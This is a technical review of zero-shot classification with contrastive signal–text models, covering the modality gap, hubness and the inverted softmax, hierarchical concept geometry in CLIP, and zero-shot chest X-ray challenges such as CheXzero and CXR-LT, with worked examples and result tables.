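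A small example shows why contrastive training allows this. Two images lie at (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8), and each caption lies exactly on its image. A true pair scores 1 and a mismatch scores 0.28, so the true pair leads by 0.72. If the captions move to (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8), a true pair scores −0.28 and a mismatch scores −1, but the lead is still 0.72. The InfoNCE loss depends only on these leads, so it is the same in both cases.

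Liang and colleagues first described the gap in 2022, according to *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025). They proposed that encoders with random starting weights place their outputs in narrow, separate cones, and that contrastive training preserves the separation. Later researchers attributed the gap to insufficient training, the temperature, mismatched pairs, captions that carry less information than the images, or the contrastive loss itself.

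Two studies from 2026 explain much of how this happens. Chowers and colleagues analysed training that starts with images and texts in two tight, distant clusters. They proved that training first shrinks each cluster's spread along the line between the clusters. Once all the images share one position along that line and all the texts share another, the pulls and pushes along it cancel under certain conditions, and the remaining training aligns the pairs only in other directions.

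A gap can form between two encoders' embeddings even when both encoders start from the same weights. In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) trained two identically initialised image encoders on altered copies of the same handwritten digits, so there was no gap at the start and no difference in the kind of data. Training at a temperature of 0.01 still pushed the encoders' average embeddings 0.75 apart, and a simple classifier identified which encoder had produced an embedding with 100% accuracy. At temperatures of 0.09 and above, the distance was only about 0.07.

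Their explanation is that some pairs are too hard to match. When a wrong caption outscores the right one, the loss at low temperature is roughly the difference between the two scores divided by the temperature T, so a T of 0.01 multiplies that difference by 100. If the encoders cannot correct the order, they can still reduce the loss by bringing all the scores closer together, which packs the captions into a tight cluster away from the image. CLIP's temperature fell to 0.01 during training, the value at which the gap in the digit experiment was largest.

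### When the gap changes the answer

If the gap lowered every class's score by the same amount, it would not affect which class wins. In practice, some anchors lie further along the gap direction than others. Let v be that direction, a the signal's position along it and b_c the anchor's. The score then splits into two parts,

s · t_c = (similarity in all other directions) + a b_c.

Since a is nearly the same for all signals, the term a b_c raises or lowers the score of class c by a nearly fixed amount. It works like the bias in an ordinary linear classifier, except that no one chose it to improve accuracy.

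Sharma and Saxena removed this term by subtracting the images' average position along v. Across three encoders and five datasets, this changed 27% of the predictions. It corrected errors on 5.8% of all images but introduced errors on 7.8%, so accuracy fell from 60.7% to 58.7%. But subtracting the full average from images and texts separately, then rescaling, raised accuracy by 2.5 points.

Closing the gap between images and text is therefore not a reliable way to improve a classifier. In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026) moved CLIP's images and text anchors towards each other by increasing amounts on ten datasets. At the best setting, this corrected 3,487 predictions but made 1,556 correct ones wrong. At the worst setting, it made 33,804 correct predictions wrong, and on average two-thirds of these new errors in each dataset fell into five classes. The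 shift adds a different bonus to each class's score, so images from other classes were misclassified into the classes with the largest bonuses. Subtracting these bonuses recovered part of the lost accuracy on most of the datasets.

Some changes to the training can work better. Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on captioned photographs. Raising the temperature to 0.70 almost eliminated the gap but cut zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 51.9% to 15.5%. Swapping the image and text embeddings in 1% of each batch reduced the gap by about 86% and raised accuracy to 54.0%. With the swap, the encoders also had to separate images from other images and texts from other texts.

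### Hubs and the inverted softmax

Some anchors attract too many signals even without any correction. In spaces with many dimensions, a few points can be the nearest neighbour of many others. *Ridge Regression, Hubness, and Zero-Shot Learning* (2015) calls these hubs. Dinu, Lazaridou and Baroni (2014), in *Improving zero-shot learning by mitigating the hubness problem*, showed that hubs push the correct labels down the list in zero-shot learning. *Balance Act* (2023) reports hubs in matching text with images, video and sound. *NeighborRetr* (2025) describes the opposite case, in which many images almost never appear among the 15 nearest to any text.

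Points near the centre of a set of embeddings are likely to be hubs. In ImageBind, the centre of a set of text queries has an average similarity of 0.454 with the individual queries, above the 0.311 between an image and its own caption. An anchor near the centre of the signals could likewise score highest for many of them without being the best description of any.

Smith, Turban and colleagues (2017), in *Offline bilingual word vectors, orthogonal transformations and the inverted softmax*, developed a correction for translating single words. An ordinary softmax takes one signal and divides its scores among the names. The inverted softmax takes one name and divides its scores among the signals:

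inverted score of name c for signal i = exp(c_ic / β) / Σ_q exp(c_qc / β),

where c_ic is the similarity of signal i to anchor c, the sum runs over all the signals q, and β is a separate temperature. Each signal then gets the name with the highest inverted score. A hub has high scores for many signals, so its sum is large and each of its inverted scores is small. In Smith and colleagues' test, this raised the share of English words matched first time to the right Italian word from 36.9% to 41.7%.

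For example, take three recordings, one of running and two of descending stairs, with β = 0.1:

| Recording | Similarity to "descending stairs" | Similarity to "running" | Inverted score, "descending stairs" | Inverted score, "running" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Stairs, first | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Stairs, second | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

Plain similarity labels all three recordings "descending stairs". The inverted scores label the first one "running" instead, because it is much more similar to that anchor than the other two are.

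In the inverted softmax, adding a constant to all of a name's similarities multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the scores don't change. The method therefore also cancels any fixed bonus that the modality gap gives to a class. But it needs a collection of signals, because with only one signal every name scores exactly 1. It can also penalise a name that wins often simply because its class is common.

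### A test on movement sensors

*Closing the Modality Gap in Zero-Shot HAR* (Ghosh, 2026) tested these steps together on human activity recognition (HAR). The data came from PAMAP2, which contains recordings of nine people wearing motion sensors on the hand, chest and ankle. Ghosh designated 14 activities as seen, including walking, ironing and climbing stairs, though one of them, playing soccer, had no training recordings. The four unseen activities were running, descending stairs, vacuum cleaning and folding laundry. The test used 194 ten-second recordings of the unseen activities, all from two people whose data was not used in training.

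Ghosh produced the anchors with a text encoder already trained on general text. The text encoder stayed fixed, and only the sensor encoder was trained, using a softmax over the anchors of the seen activities. Ghosh used three kinds of text for the anchors: plain names, rich descriptions of the body's movements, and distinctive descriptions that favoured words specific to one activity.

When the encoder was trained on names, the average sensor embedding of a seen activity had a similarity of 0.30 to its text. Training on rich descriptions raised this to 0.63, and training on distinctive ones raised it to 0.69. But Ghosh measured all three encoders against the rich descriptions, which put the name-trained encoder at a disadvantage, and the figures cover only seen activities. The drawback of descriptions for unseen activities was that their shared vocabulary about movement made the anchors more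 alike. The average similarity between two different anchors rose from 0.29 with names to 0.50 with rich descriptions and 0.44 with distinctive ones.

The table gives accuracy on the four unseen activities and macro F1, the average of their F1 scores. "Corrected" means Ghosh subtracted a common average from all the embeddings and then used the inverted softmax.

| Text used in training | Anchors in the test | Scoring | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
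|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Names | Cosine | 58.3% | 0.34 |
| Names | Rich descriptions | Corrected | 55% | 0.35 |
| Rich descriptions | Rich descriptions | Cosine | 40% | 0.29 |
| Rich descriptions | Rich descriptions | Corrected | 45% | 0.33 |
| Distinctive descriptions | Distinctive descriptions | Cosine | 64.4% | 0.42 |
| Distinctive descriptions | Distinctive descriptions | Corrected | 73.2% | 0.58 |

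The two versions in the headline comparison, at 58.3% and 73.2%, differ in both the text and the scoring. With plain cosine scoring, switching from names to distinctive descriptions added 6.1 points, and the scoring correction added another 8.8. The encoder trained on names also had only 15 passes through the data, against a maximum of 40. Longer training and richer text were not enough by themselves, since the rich descriptions did worse than the names.

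Folding laundry made up 51% of the test recordings, so a program that always gave that answer would score 51%. The baseline scored 58.3%, which is not much better. It recognised 95% of the laundry recordings and every recording of descending stairs, but only 4% of vacuum cleaning and none of the running. The macro F1 of 0.34 reflects this uneven performance better than the accuracy does.

The correction mainly helped with running. With distinctive descriptions and plain cosine, the model recognised 3% of the running recordings. With the correction it recognised 74%, but its recognition of descending stairs fell from 100% to 59%, as expected if plain cosine had been wrongly matching running recordings to the stairs anchor.

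Ghosh found no hubs using the usual test, which measures how skewed the number of signals per anchor is, and attributes the improvement to the modality gap. With four anchors, though, the test can miss hubs. If half the recordings went to each of two anchors and none went to the other two, the skewness would be zero.

These results come from one training run per version and one pair of test people. Ghosh tried to repeat the test with other people held out, but not everyone had recorded all four activities. Ghosh also chose β by comparing macro F1 across nine values, which would inflate the 73.2% if those scores came from the test recordings.

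Vacuum cleaning remained the hardest activity. Its best result was 43%, from a version that used the seen activities to learn a linear map from text anchors to sensor embeddings. Ghosh attributes the difficulty to the combination of slow walking and arm movements, which no seen activity resembles.

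## Why a new concept lands near related ones

A model can recognise a new concept only if it places the concept's name and the matching recording or image in the same region of the shared space. The text encoder places the name using the words in it and what the encoder has learned about language. The signal encoder places the recording or image using features that input has in common with training signals. Either encoder can misplace its input even when the other does not.

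### The name's route and the signal's route

A text encoder trained on ordinary text tends to place "obstructive apnoea" near "central apnoea", since the phrases share a word and appear in similar contexts. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, studied how this kind of learning produces a hierarchy in word vectors like those DeViSE used. They start from the fact that which words occur together depends on the words' categories. They then derive that the directions in which the vectors vary most separate broad categories, while directions with less variation separate narrower ones. If so, a text encoder should be better at putting an unfamiliar name in the right broad category than at getting its details right.

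The signal encoder works only from the signal. In both kinds of apnoea the airflow stops, so an encoder that has learned to detect missing airflow in one will detect it in the other, provided it reuses the same features. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) examines a case where it does not. CLIP-style models did poorly on quick line drawings of classes they had seen only in other styles. Inside the image encoder, line drawings produced noticeably different features from the other styles and passed through different groups of neurons. The encoder may have learned to handle drawings separately, which would explain why its knowledge of a class from photographs did not help.

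An image encoder can also learn useful features without any text. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023) maps the embeddings of ordinary image encoders, trained on about 0.3% as many images as CLIP, into CLIP's space, where CLIP's text anchors can classify the images. On the unseen classes tested, these encoders performed about as well as CLIP's own image encoder, and sometimes better.

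In *BIOCLIP 2*, Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP-style model of the same name on 214 million images of organisms with their species names and classifications. Its embeddings arrange finches by beak size, although the labels don't include beak size. On a set of plankton images, the model chose the right name 3.9% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the original CLIP and 1.2% for guessing. When five labelled images per class replaced the names, BioCLIP 2 reached 50.5% and CLIP 48.2%. The image embeddings therefore held much of the information needed to tell the classes apart, but the embeddings of the names were not near those of the right images. On fungi both methods worked, and BioCLIP 2 did better with names (83.8%) than with one labelled image per class (70.3%).

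### What happens when the descriptions are swapped

Wen, Song and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether the two routes have to agree in *Teaching neural decoders with language*. They used brain recordings from 35 people watching flickering lights. A light that flickers 10.6 times a second produces a rhythm of the same frequency in the visual part of the brain, and this response is called an SSVEP. The recordings covered 40 frequencies, from 8.0 to 15.8 Hz in steps of 0.2, and each frequency had a description such as "A neural SSVEP signal at 10.6 Hz". A fixed, pretrained text encoder embedded the descriptions. Contrastive training then fitted the brain encoder and two linear maps, one on the brain side and one on the text side.

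Wen and colleagues left the recordings and descriptions of five frequencies out of training, and repeated this eight times so that each frequency was left out once. Given one second of recording and the five new descriptions, the model chose the correct description about 91% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

They then trained the model again with the descriptions of the familiar frequencies swapped, so that each had another's description. Accuracy on these frequencies did not change significantly once they reversed the swap in the model's answers. Training can attach any set of labels to classes it has examples of, much as Basaran and colleagues found with random vectors. But accuracy on the new frequencies fell almost to chance, even though their descriptions were correct. The model had been using the relationships between descriptions to infer those between recordings, and the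 swap made those inferences wrong.

The task suits this method unusually well, because frequencies and the numbers that name them both form a line. A standard signal-processing method that needs no training examples reaches 89% on the same one-second recordings. The language model's advantage is larger on 0.6-second recordings, at about 81% against 70%. The model also chose only from the five new frequencies. If the 35 familiar ones had been included, it might have picked a familiar frequency 0.2 Hz away, as DeViSE tended to pick its training classes.

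The same method failed to recognise new words from brain recordings of people reading Chinese aloud, although it was right 60% of the time on the 61 words it had trained on. Wen and colleagues do not establish why it failed. One likely reason is that the descriptions contained English translations, so the text embeddings grouped words by meaning, while much of the brain activity in speaking depends on sounds and mouth movements, which can differ between Chinese words with similar meanings.

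### Measuring the hierarchy

Flicker frequencies lie on a line, but most concepts form a tree: a labrador is a dog, and a dog is an animal. Nguyen, Ding and colleagues, in *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, measured how far CLIP's embeddings follow such a tree. They call the property hierarchical angular separation. It holds if

cos(h_a, h_d) > cos(h_a, h_o)

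for every concept a that has narrower concepts below it, every concept d anywhere below a, and every concept o that is neither below a nor above it. Here h stands for a concept's embedding. "Dog" must be more similar to every breed of dog than to "cat", "fish" or "teapot". "Animal" is exempt from the comparison because it lies above "dog".

Real embeddings satisfy this only partly, so Nguyen and colleagues count violations. They find the breed least similar to "dog", then count the concepts outside the dog branch that are at least as similar to "dog" as that breed is. If the breed scores 0.70 and 30 out of 1,000 outside concepts score 0.70 or more, the violation rate for "dog" is 3%. To limit the effect of outliers, they ignore the 5% of concepts in the branch that are least similar to "dog".

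They applied this to ImageNet's 1.28 million training images and WordNet's tree of concepts, averaging the embeddings of all the images under each one. For comparison, they shuffled the classes among the ends of the tree's branches.

| Embeddings | Violation rate | With the tree shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 26.5% | 51.0% |
| Untrained CLIP image encoder | 27.9% | 56.8% |
| Trained CLIP image encoder | 2.95% | 32.9% |
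| Random vectors | 76.0% | 76.3% |

The shuffled rates differ because a parent's embedding is the average of its children's, so parent and child are somewhat similar under any tree. The evidence for a real hierarchy is therefore the difference between the two columns, which is large for all three kinds of image embedding and absent for random vectors.

Averaging could easily have produced a false result. If the same photographs contribute to "labrador" and to "dog", the two averages will be alike even when the embeddings are random. When the test allowed this overlap, random vectors had a violation rate of only 1.2%. Nguyen and colleagues removed the problem by splitting the photographs of each class in half and comparing averages from one half with averages from the other. The rate for random vectors rose to 76%, while the rates for real images hardly changed.

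Photographs of related things are somewhat alike as grids of pixels before any learning. Nguyen and colleagues do not explain why. An encoder with random weights preserves this likeness, and training strengthens it greatly. A bird dataset with its own family tree gave the same pattern, with violations falling from 33.6% before training to 3.8% after. This likeness helps place the signal of an absent concept near those of related concepts, at least for photographs. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure recordings of breathing, brain activity or movement.

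By contrast, CLIP's text encoder had high violation rates at every level of the tree when its weights were random, and the rates became low only after training. The spellings of "labrador" and "corgi" don't show that the two are related, so a text encoder that starts from random weights has to learn this.

### How text picks up the hierarchy from images

Nguyen and colleagues trace this learning to how people caption photographs. People may caption a photograph of a labrador with "labrador", "dog" or "animal", so "labrador" occurs only with pictures of labradors, while "dog" occurs with pictures of every breed. Contrastive training pulls each word towards the images it accompanies, so "dog" ends up near the average of all the dog pictures.

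Suppose images of labradors lie at (0.8, 0.6, 0), corgis at (0.8, −0.6, 0) and cats at (0, 0, 1). The word "dog" appears equally often with labradors and corgis, so suppose it lies at their average, (0.8, 0, 0). Its cosine similarity is then 0.8 to each breed and 0 to cats. The word's position follows from the arrangement of the images, although no caption says that a corgi is a dog.

To prove a general version, Nguyen and colleagues hold the image embeddings fixed and let the text embedding of each concept move freely. With a simplified contrastive loss, the best text embedding for concept k points in the direction

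z̄_k − ξ_k z̄,

where z̄_k is the average of the images captioned with k, z̄ is the average of all images, and ξ_k is a positive number that depends on how often k occurs. Subtracting the overall average shifts every text embedding along the same line, away from the centre of the images, which may be another reason for the modality gap. If the shift and the random variation between images are small enough, any comparison that holds by a clear margin among the images also holds in the text. The violation rate for text can then be no higher than the share of image comparisons that fail or nearly fail. For InfoNCE, the proof also requires a strong penalty on long embeddings.

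Nguyen and colleagues used the formula to calculate the best text embeddings for real CLIP image embeddings and found a violation rate of 9.6%. When they shuffled the broader captions among the images, keeping the number of each caption the same, the rate rose to 54%. The lower rate therefore depends on which images a word accompanies, not only on how often the word appears.

In the other experiment, they trained both of CLIP's encoders from scratch on ImageNet with three kinds of caption. Captions drawn from all levels of the tree gave the fewest violations in text from the first pass through the data onward. Shuffled captions left the rate high, and captions that named only the narrowest class came in between. The text encoder trained on these narrow captions never saw the broader names as captions, but it still learned something about where they belong, since class names such as "Eskimo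 dog" contain some of the broader words.

The proof covers much less than actual training. It does not cover images and text changing together, and it replaces the text encoder with free vectors that contain no information about words. Its condition on the size of the disturbances also fails for the real CLIP embeddings that Nguyen and colleagues tried. It would require a margin above 2, the largest possible difference between two cosines, so the proof guarantees nothing for those embeddings. The hierarchy still carried over with some losses, as the images had only 2.95% violations. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the proof allows for disturbances in the worst possible directions, whereas the real ones all point the same way and largely cancel out.

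### Detecting a concept is easier than telling it from its siblings

Hierarchical angular separation does not require the narrowest concepts in the tree to be distinct from one another. It depends on how "dog" compares with its breeds and with everything else, but not on how labradors compare with corgis. The property could hold perfectly even if every breed had exactly the same embedding, so a model can have a nearly ideal hierarchy and still be unable to tell sibling concepts apart.

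To see how this affects classification, write each sibling's text anchor as a shared part plus a distinguishing part. Let u be the direction for what obstructive and central apnoea have in common, and v the direction for how they differ, with u and v at right angles and of length one. The anchors might be

central = 0.95u + 0.31v

obstructive = 0.95u − 0.31v.

An obstructive recording might have the embedding 0.9u − 0.1v, plus a part that reflects the individual sleeper. That part is at right angles to all the anchors, so it does not affect the scores. "Deep sleep" is the example of an unrelated anchor, at right angles to both u and v.

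| Anchor | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Obstructive apnoea | 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.31 | 0.886 |
| Central apnoea | 0.9 × 0.95 − 0.1 × 0.31 | 0.824 |
| Deep sleep | 0 | 0 |

The right anchor scores 0.89 higher than the unrelated one but only 0.06 higher than its sibling. The shared part contributes 0.855 to both apnoea scores, so it cancels when we compare them, leaving a difference of 2 × 0.1 × 0.31, or about 0.06.

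Small disturbances can now cause many errors. If obstructive recordings vary along v with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 16% of them fall on the central side and get the wrong name. Variation of that size would almost never cause the model to name one "deep sleep".

In general, for anchors au ± bv and a signal with components p along u and −q along v, the matching anchor, au − bv, scores ap + bq higher than an unrelated anchor and 2bq higher than its sibling. Detection can succeed on the shared part, ap, alone. Telling siblings apart requires both b and q to be large enough, so the names must differ and the recordings must differ in the same direction.

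A new name may not land in the right place along v. In the next table, only the obstructive anchor moves, and the central anchor stays where training put it. The central anchor scores 0.886 on a typical central recording, 0.9u + 0.1v, and 0.824 on the obstructive recording. The direction w is at right angles to u and v and represents a difference in wording that has no counterpart in the recordings.

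| Where "obstructive apnoea" lands | Score on obstructive recording | Score on central recording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95u − 0.31v (the right place) | 0.886 | 0.824 | Both correct |
| 0.95u + 0.31w | 0.855 | 0.855 | Both correct, by 0.03 |
| u (the shared part only) | 0.900 | 0.900 | Both called obstructive |
| 0.90u + 0.44v (the wrong side) | 0.766 | 0.854 | Both called central |

In every row, "obstructive apnoea" scores more than 0.75 higher than "deep sleep" on both recordings. Any test against unrelated concepts would therefore suggest that the model has placed the new name well, although in two of the four cases it cannot tell obstructive from central apnoea at all. An overall AUROC can also hide this failure. If 5% of the negative recordings are central apnoeas, a model that orders the two apnoeas at random but ranks all the other recordings correctly still has an AUROC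 of 0.975.

These vectors are invented, but real scores can also be split into parts. In *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026) fitted a matrix that turns both an image and a class name into lists of weights on described features, such as "has feathers" and "made of metal". The matching score is then the sum, over all features, of the image's weight times the name's weight. If two bird species have the same weight on "has feathers", that feature adds the same amount to both scores and cannot help to choose between them.

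Scoring this way reduced CLIP's accuracy on a dataset of bird species only from 47.4% to 46.5%, averaged over the classes used to fit the matrix and the classes left out. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes the drop was larger, from 53.0% to 48.1%, so the sum only approximates what CLIP computes. The described features also overlap in meaning, unlike u and v above.

Siblings at the bottom of a tree with many levels tend to be very close together. In their synthetic experiments, Nguyen and colleagues build each child concept by adding an offset to its parent. Each offset is at right angles to the parent, and the offsets of all siblings add up to zero. The apnoea example has the same form, with two children. Each anchor lies 18° from u, and the similarity between the two anchors is 0.81. With five children at the same angle, the similarity between any two would be 0.88.

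To keep branches apart in this construction, the angle has to shrink from one level to the next. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the branches stay apart if each angle is at most a quarter of the one above. If the first angle is 60°, the next two are at most 15° and 3.75°, and two siblings at the third level, such as a labrador and a corgi, have a similarity of at least 0.99, even though the labrador is kept far from a cat.

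### Training never separates an unseen name from its siblings

Contrastive training can widen the small gap between two closely related concepts when their captions appear in the same batch, but it can't do this for a concept whose name never appears in the captions.

Nguyen and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for their free text vectors, in which every concept that no caption mentions ends up with the same embedding. If no caption mentioned "obstructive apnoea", "central apnoea" or "toucan", the two kinds of apnoea would be no closer to each other than to "toucan". Swapping the vectors of two names that never occur leaves the loss unchanged, and since there is only one best solution, the two vectors must be equal. With the simplified loss, the shared vector points directly away from the average image.

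Real models avoid this because their text encoders process words, so the embeddings of related phrases start out close and tend to move together during training. That movement may take the new name in a useful direction or only carry it along with the related name, and the loss has no term that would correct this.

Training does not directly correct how the model represents either the name or the signals of a concept that is absent from the training data. When a concept is only unnamed, its signals can still be in the data, so training can correct how the model represents them.

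### What a UMAP plot can show

Researchers often illustrate the position of a new concept with a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, as Xu and colleagues do for SleepLM. UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), a common method for drawing such maps, finds each point's nearest neighbours in the full embedding space, typically 15, and links the point to them. It then arranges the points on the page so that linked points lie close together and unlinked ones lie apart.

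A UMAP plot can suggest which groups mix in the encoder's embeddings. If recordings of obstructive apnoea appear among those of central apnoea and far from quiet breathing, the encoder probably treats the two apnoeas as similar. The evidence is stronger if the pattern remains after changing the number of neighbours and the random starting arrangement.

Distances on a UMAP plot are much less reliable. UMAP measures how close two points are relative to the spacing around each of them, so a tight group and a loose one can appear the same size. When two groups have few links between them, the width of the gap on the plot barely reflects how far apart they really are. A margin of 0.06 and a margin of 0.89 could both appear as a clear gap. UMAP can also split one continuous spread of points into separate groups.

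Any flat map distorts some of the distances between embeddings. Four embeddings at right angles to one another are all equally far apart, which is impossible for four points on a page. A shared space with hundreds of dimensions has room for hundreds of such embeddings.

The modality gap also makes plots that include both signals and text harder to interpret. A recording's nearest neighbours are mostly other recordings, and a phrase's are mostly other phrases, so UMAP tends to draw two separate clusters even when the model matches recordings to phrases well. Plotting only the recordings avoids this but leaves out where the model places the concept's name. The cosine similarities between each recording and its own anchor, its siblings' anchors, and unrelated anchors reflect the positions of both the recordings and the names.

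## Findings described in reports but never labelled: chest X-rays, heart and brain recordings

Hospitals usually keep a written report with each X-ray, heart trace or brain recording, so researchers can train a signal–text model on existing pairs without collecting labels. The reports mention many findings that no one has turned into a class label. The training text still names most of them, and the model may have been trained on hundreds of reports that mention a given finding, each paired with the matching X-ray or recording.

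### CheXzero

The best-known early example is CheXzero, which Tiu, Talius and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images*. They started from CLIP's weights and continued the contrastive training on 377,110 pairs of chest X-rays and reports from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from one American medical centre. From each report they used only the "impression", the radiologist's short summary. They tested for each finding with a pair of phrases, such as "atelectasis" and "no atelectasis".

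They then tested the model on PadChest, a Spanish collection in which radiologists had labelled 39,053 X-rays. Of the 57 findings with more than 50 cases each, CheXzero reached an AUROC of at least 0.9 on 6 and at least 0.7 on 38. The other 19 were below 0.7. For eight categories, Tiu and colleagues give a comparison with CheXNet, an ordinary classifier trained on PadChest's own labels:

| Category | CheXzero (no labels) | CheXNet (PadChest labels) |
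|---|---|---|
| Oedema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.961 | 0.939 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.898 | 0.908 |
| Consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) | 0.871 | 0.840 |
| Atelectasis | 0.798 | 0.794 |
| Pneumonia | 0.789 | 0.806 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.766 | 0.873 |
| No finding | 0.755 | 0.871 |
| Lesion | 0.651 | 0.707 |

CheXzero did better on three of the eight, although its training data came from another country. It was furthest behind on "no finding" and pneumothorax. The model may do worse on small findings because it shrinks every X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels, and Tiu and colleagues suggest using larger images for them.

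On 500 X-rays from Stanford's CheXpert collection, CheXzero's average F1 over five conditions was 0.606, against 0.619 for three radiologists. The difference was not significant. The model's yes-or-no answers did depend on labels, because Tiu and colleagues used a labelled validation set to choose a cut-off for each condition, the training settings, and the ten versions of the model whose answers they averaged.

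They also warn against expecting the model to do well on a condition that the reports never mention or that the reports describe in different words.

### Five held-out findings in 2024

The CXR-LT contests more deliberately tested models on findings they had no training labels for. For the 2024 contest, Lin, Holste and colleagues (*CXR-LT 2024*, 2025) labelled the MIMIC-CXR X-rays for 45 findings. They gave the teams training labels for 40 and kept the other five for a zero-shot test on 78,946 X-rays. The three best teams scored mAPs of 0.129, 0.116 and 0.110, and AUROCs of 0.74, 0.67 and 0.74. On the 40 findings with training labels, the best mAP was 0.281.

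The winning team's results varied widely between the five findings:

| Held-out finding | Average precision | Cases missed at a cut-off of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hilum (an abnormality where vessels and airways enter the lung) | 0.359 | 100% |
| Scoliosis (a sideways curve of the spine) | 0.205 | 76% |
| Cardiomyopathy (disease of the heart muscle) | 0.036 | 96% |
| Osteopenia (low bone density) | 0.034 | 89% |
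| Bulla (a large air pocket in the lung) | 0.013 | 100% |

The model ranked hilum cases better than any others, yet at the cut-off it missed every one of them.

Some of the scores are low partly because the findings are rare, and average precision falls with rarity. Rare findings scored low even when models had labels to train on. Infarction (lung tissue that has died for lack of blood) was one of the 40 findings with training labels, yet none of the four best models exceeded an average precision of 0.011 on it. On the 16 rarest labelled findings, the best mean average precision (mAP) was 0.136, about the same as the 0.129 that the best zero-shot model achieved on the five zero-shot findings.

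The five "zero-shot" findings were also not entirely new. A text-analysis program had extracted their labels from the MIMIC-CXR reports, so the reports must mention them. The winning team searched those reports for examples of each finding and trained on them, which turned part of the task into learning from a few labelled examples. The third-placed team ignored the contest's labels and used GPT-4 to produce new ones from the reports.

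### Six held-out findings in 2026

Dong, Lin and colleagues describe the next contest in *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026) and, at greater length, in *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026). The training set contained 142,928 PadChest X-rays with labels for 30 findings. The six held-out findings were adenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes), bulla, goitre (an enlarged thyroid gland), infarction, osteopenia and scoliosis. The test used 305 X-rays from PadChest and 79 from a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection. Radiologists helped label all of these test images.

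| Entry | mAP | AUROC | F1 at a cut-off of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner (CVMAIL × MIHL) | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| Second | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Third | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Fourth | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Three entries tied for fifth | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| The same winner on the 30 seen findings | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.35 |

Four of the seven entries scored at or near the level of guessing. The winner scored well above it, but its drop in mAP from 0.59 on seen findings to 0.43 on unseen ones understates the difference, because guessing scores higher in the zero-shot test. Every X-ray in that test showed at least one of the six findings, so each finding appeared in at least a sixth of the images on average, and guessing gives an mAP of about 0.17. In the test of seen findings, entries at the level of guessing scored about 0.06. The winner therefore scored about ten times the guessing level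 on seen findings and about two and a half times on unseen ones.

Every X-ray in the test showed at least one of the six findings, so the test also covered a narrower task than detection in ordinary patients. The AUROC for scoliosis, for example, measures how well the model separates X-rays showing scoliosis from those showing goitre, osteopenia or another of the six, not how often it would raise a false alarm on a healthy chest.

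The findings were hard for people to identify too. Dong and colleagues had two radiologists review 159 candidate X-rays from the NIH collection. The radiologists agreed on a finding in only 30 of the 79 X-rays that entered the test, and a third radiologist with 21 years of experience settled the other 49.

The 2026 and 2024 scores cannot be compared to measure progress. Dong and colleagues write that they kept the same five held-out findings and added goitre, but the lists differ. The 2024 contest held out cardiomyopathy and hilum, and gave training labels for adenopathy and infarction. Its test set also contained the usual mix of patients, most of whom did not have the finding being tested.

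*Handling Supervision Scarcity in Chest X-Ray Classification* (2026) describes how the winning team used a different model for each half of the contest. For the 30 seen findings, the team trained an ordinary image classifier on the labels. For the six unseen findings, it used an existing signal–text model, WhyXrayCLIP, without further training. It wrote several descriptions of each finding and averaged their cosine similarities to the X-ray. The classifier for the seen findings used no text, which weakens Dong and colleagues' conclusion that the team's success on both halves supports aligning images with medical text.

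The second- and third-placed teams did train further on the contest's X-rays. The second started from CheXzero and added a part that learned from the 30 labelled findings. The team tuned it by hiding six labels at a time and checking how well the model recognised those findings. The third fine-tuned its model on the contest data and built a typical example of each unseen finding from the X-rays that the model matched to it most confidently. Both did worse than WhyXrayCLIP, which had no further training. Training on seen findings may have biased the models towards them, but the teams also started from different models, which could also explain the gap.

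### Good ranking with a poor cut-off

The winner had the best mAP and AUROC by a wide margin, but its F1 was 0.12, about half the 0.2303 scored by the three entries at the level of guessing. A program that answered "yes" to all six findings for every X-ray would also score exactly 0.2303. If a fraction p of the images show a finding, always answering "yes" finds every case with a precision of p, so the F1 is 2p / (1 + p).

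A model that found every case would have a precision of at least p, so it could not score lower than this. The winning model must therefore have missed cases of at least some findings, even though it tended to rank those cases above X-rays without the finding.

The team's scoring rule makes such a failure easy. It converts the average similarity c into a probability with

P(finding) = 1 / (1 + exp(−5c)),

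so a cut-off of 0.5 means answering "yes" whenever the average similarity is above zero. Nothing in contrastive training makes zero the dividing line, and the modality gap shifts all the scores of a given phrase by a nearly fixed amount.

Suppose two of ten X-rays show scoliosis. The table gives three versions of the same model, which differ only in a constant added to every similarity:

| Similarity with scoliosis | Similarity without | AUROC | Answers at 0.5 | F1 |
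|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | −0.08 | 1.0 | "No" to all ten | 0 |
| 0.03 | −0.03 | 1.0 | All correct | 1.0 |
| 0.18 | 0.12 | 1.0 | "Yes" to all ten | 0.33 |

All three rank the X-rays perfectly, but only the second gives useful answers. A user with some labelled X-rays could use them to correct the cut-off, as Tiu and colleagues did for CheXzero, but without any they would have to guess. The contest also gave teams little reason to fix this, because it ranked them by mAP and used the other measures only to break ties.

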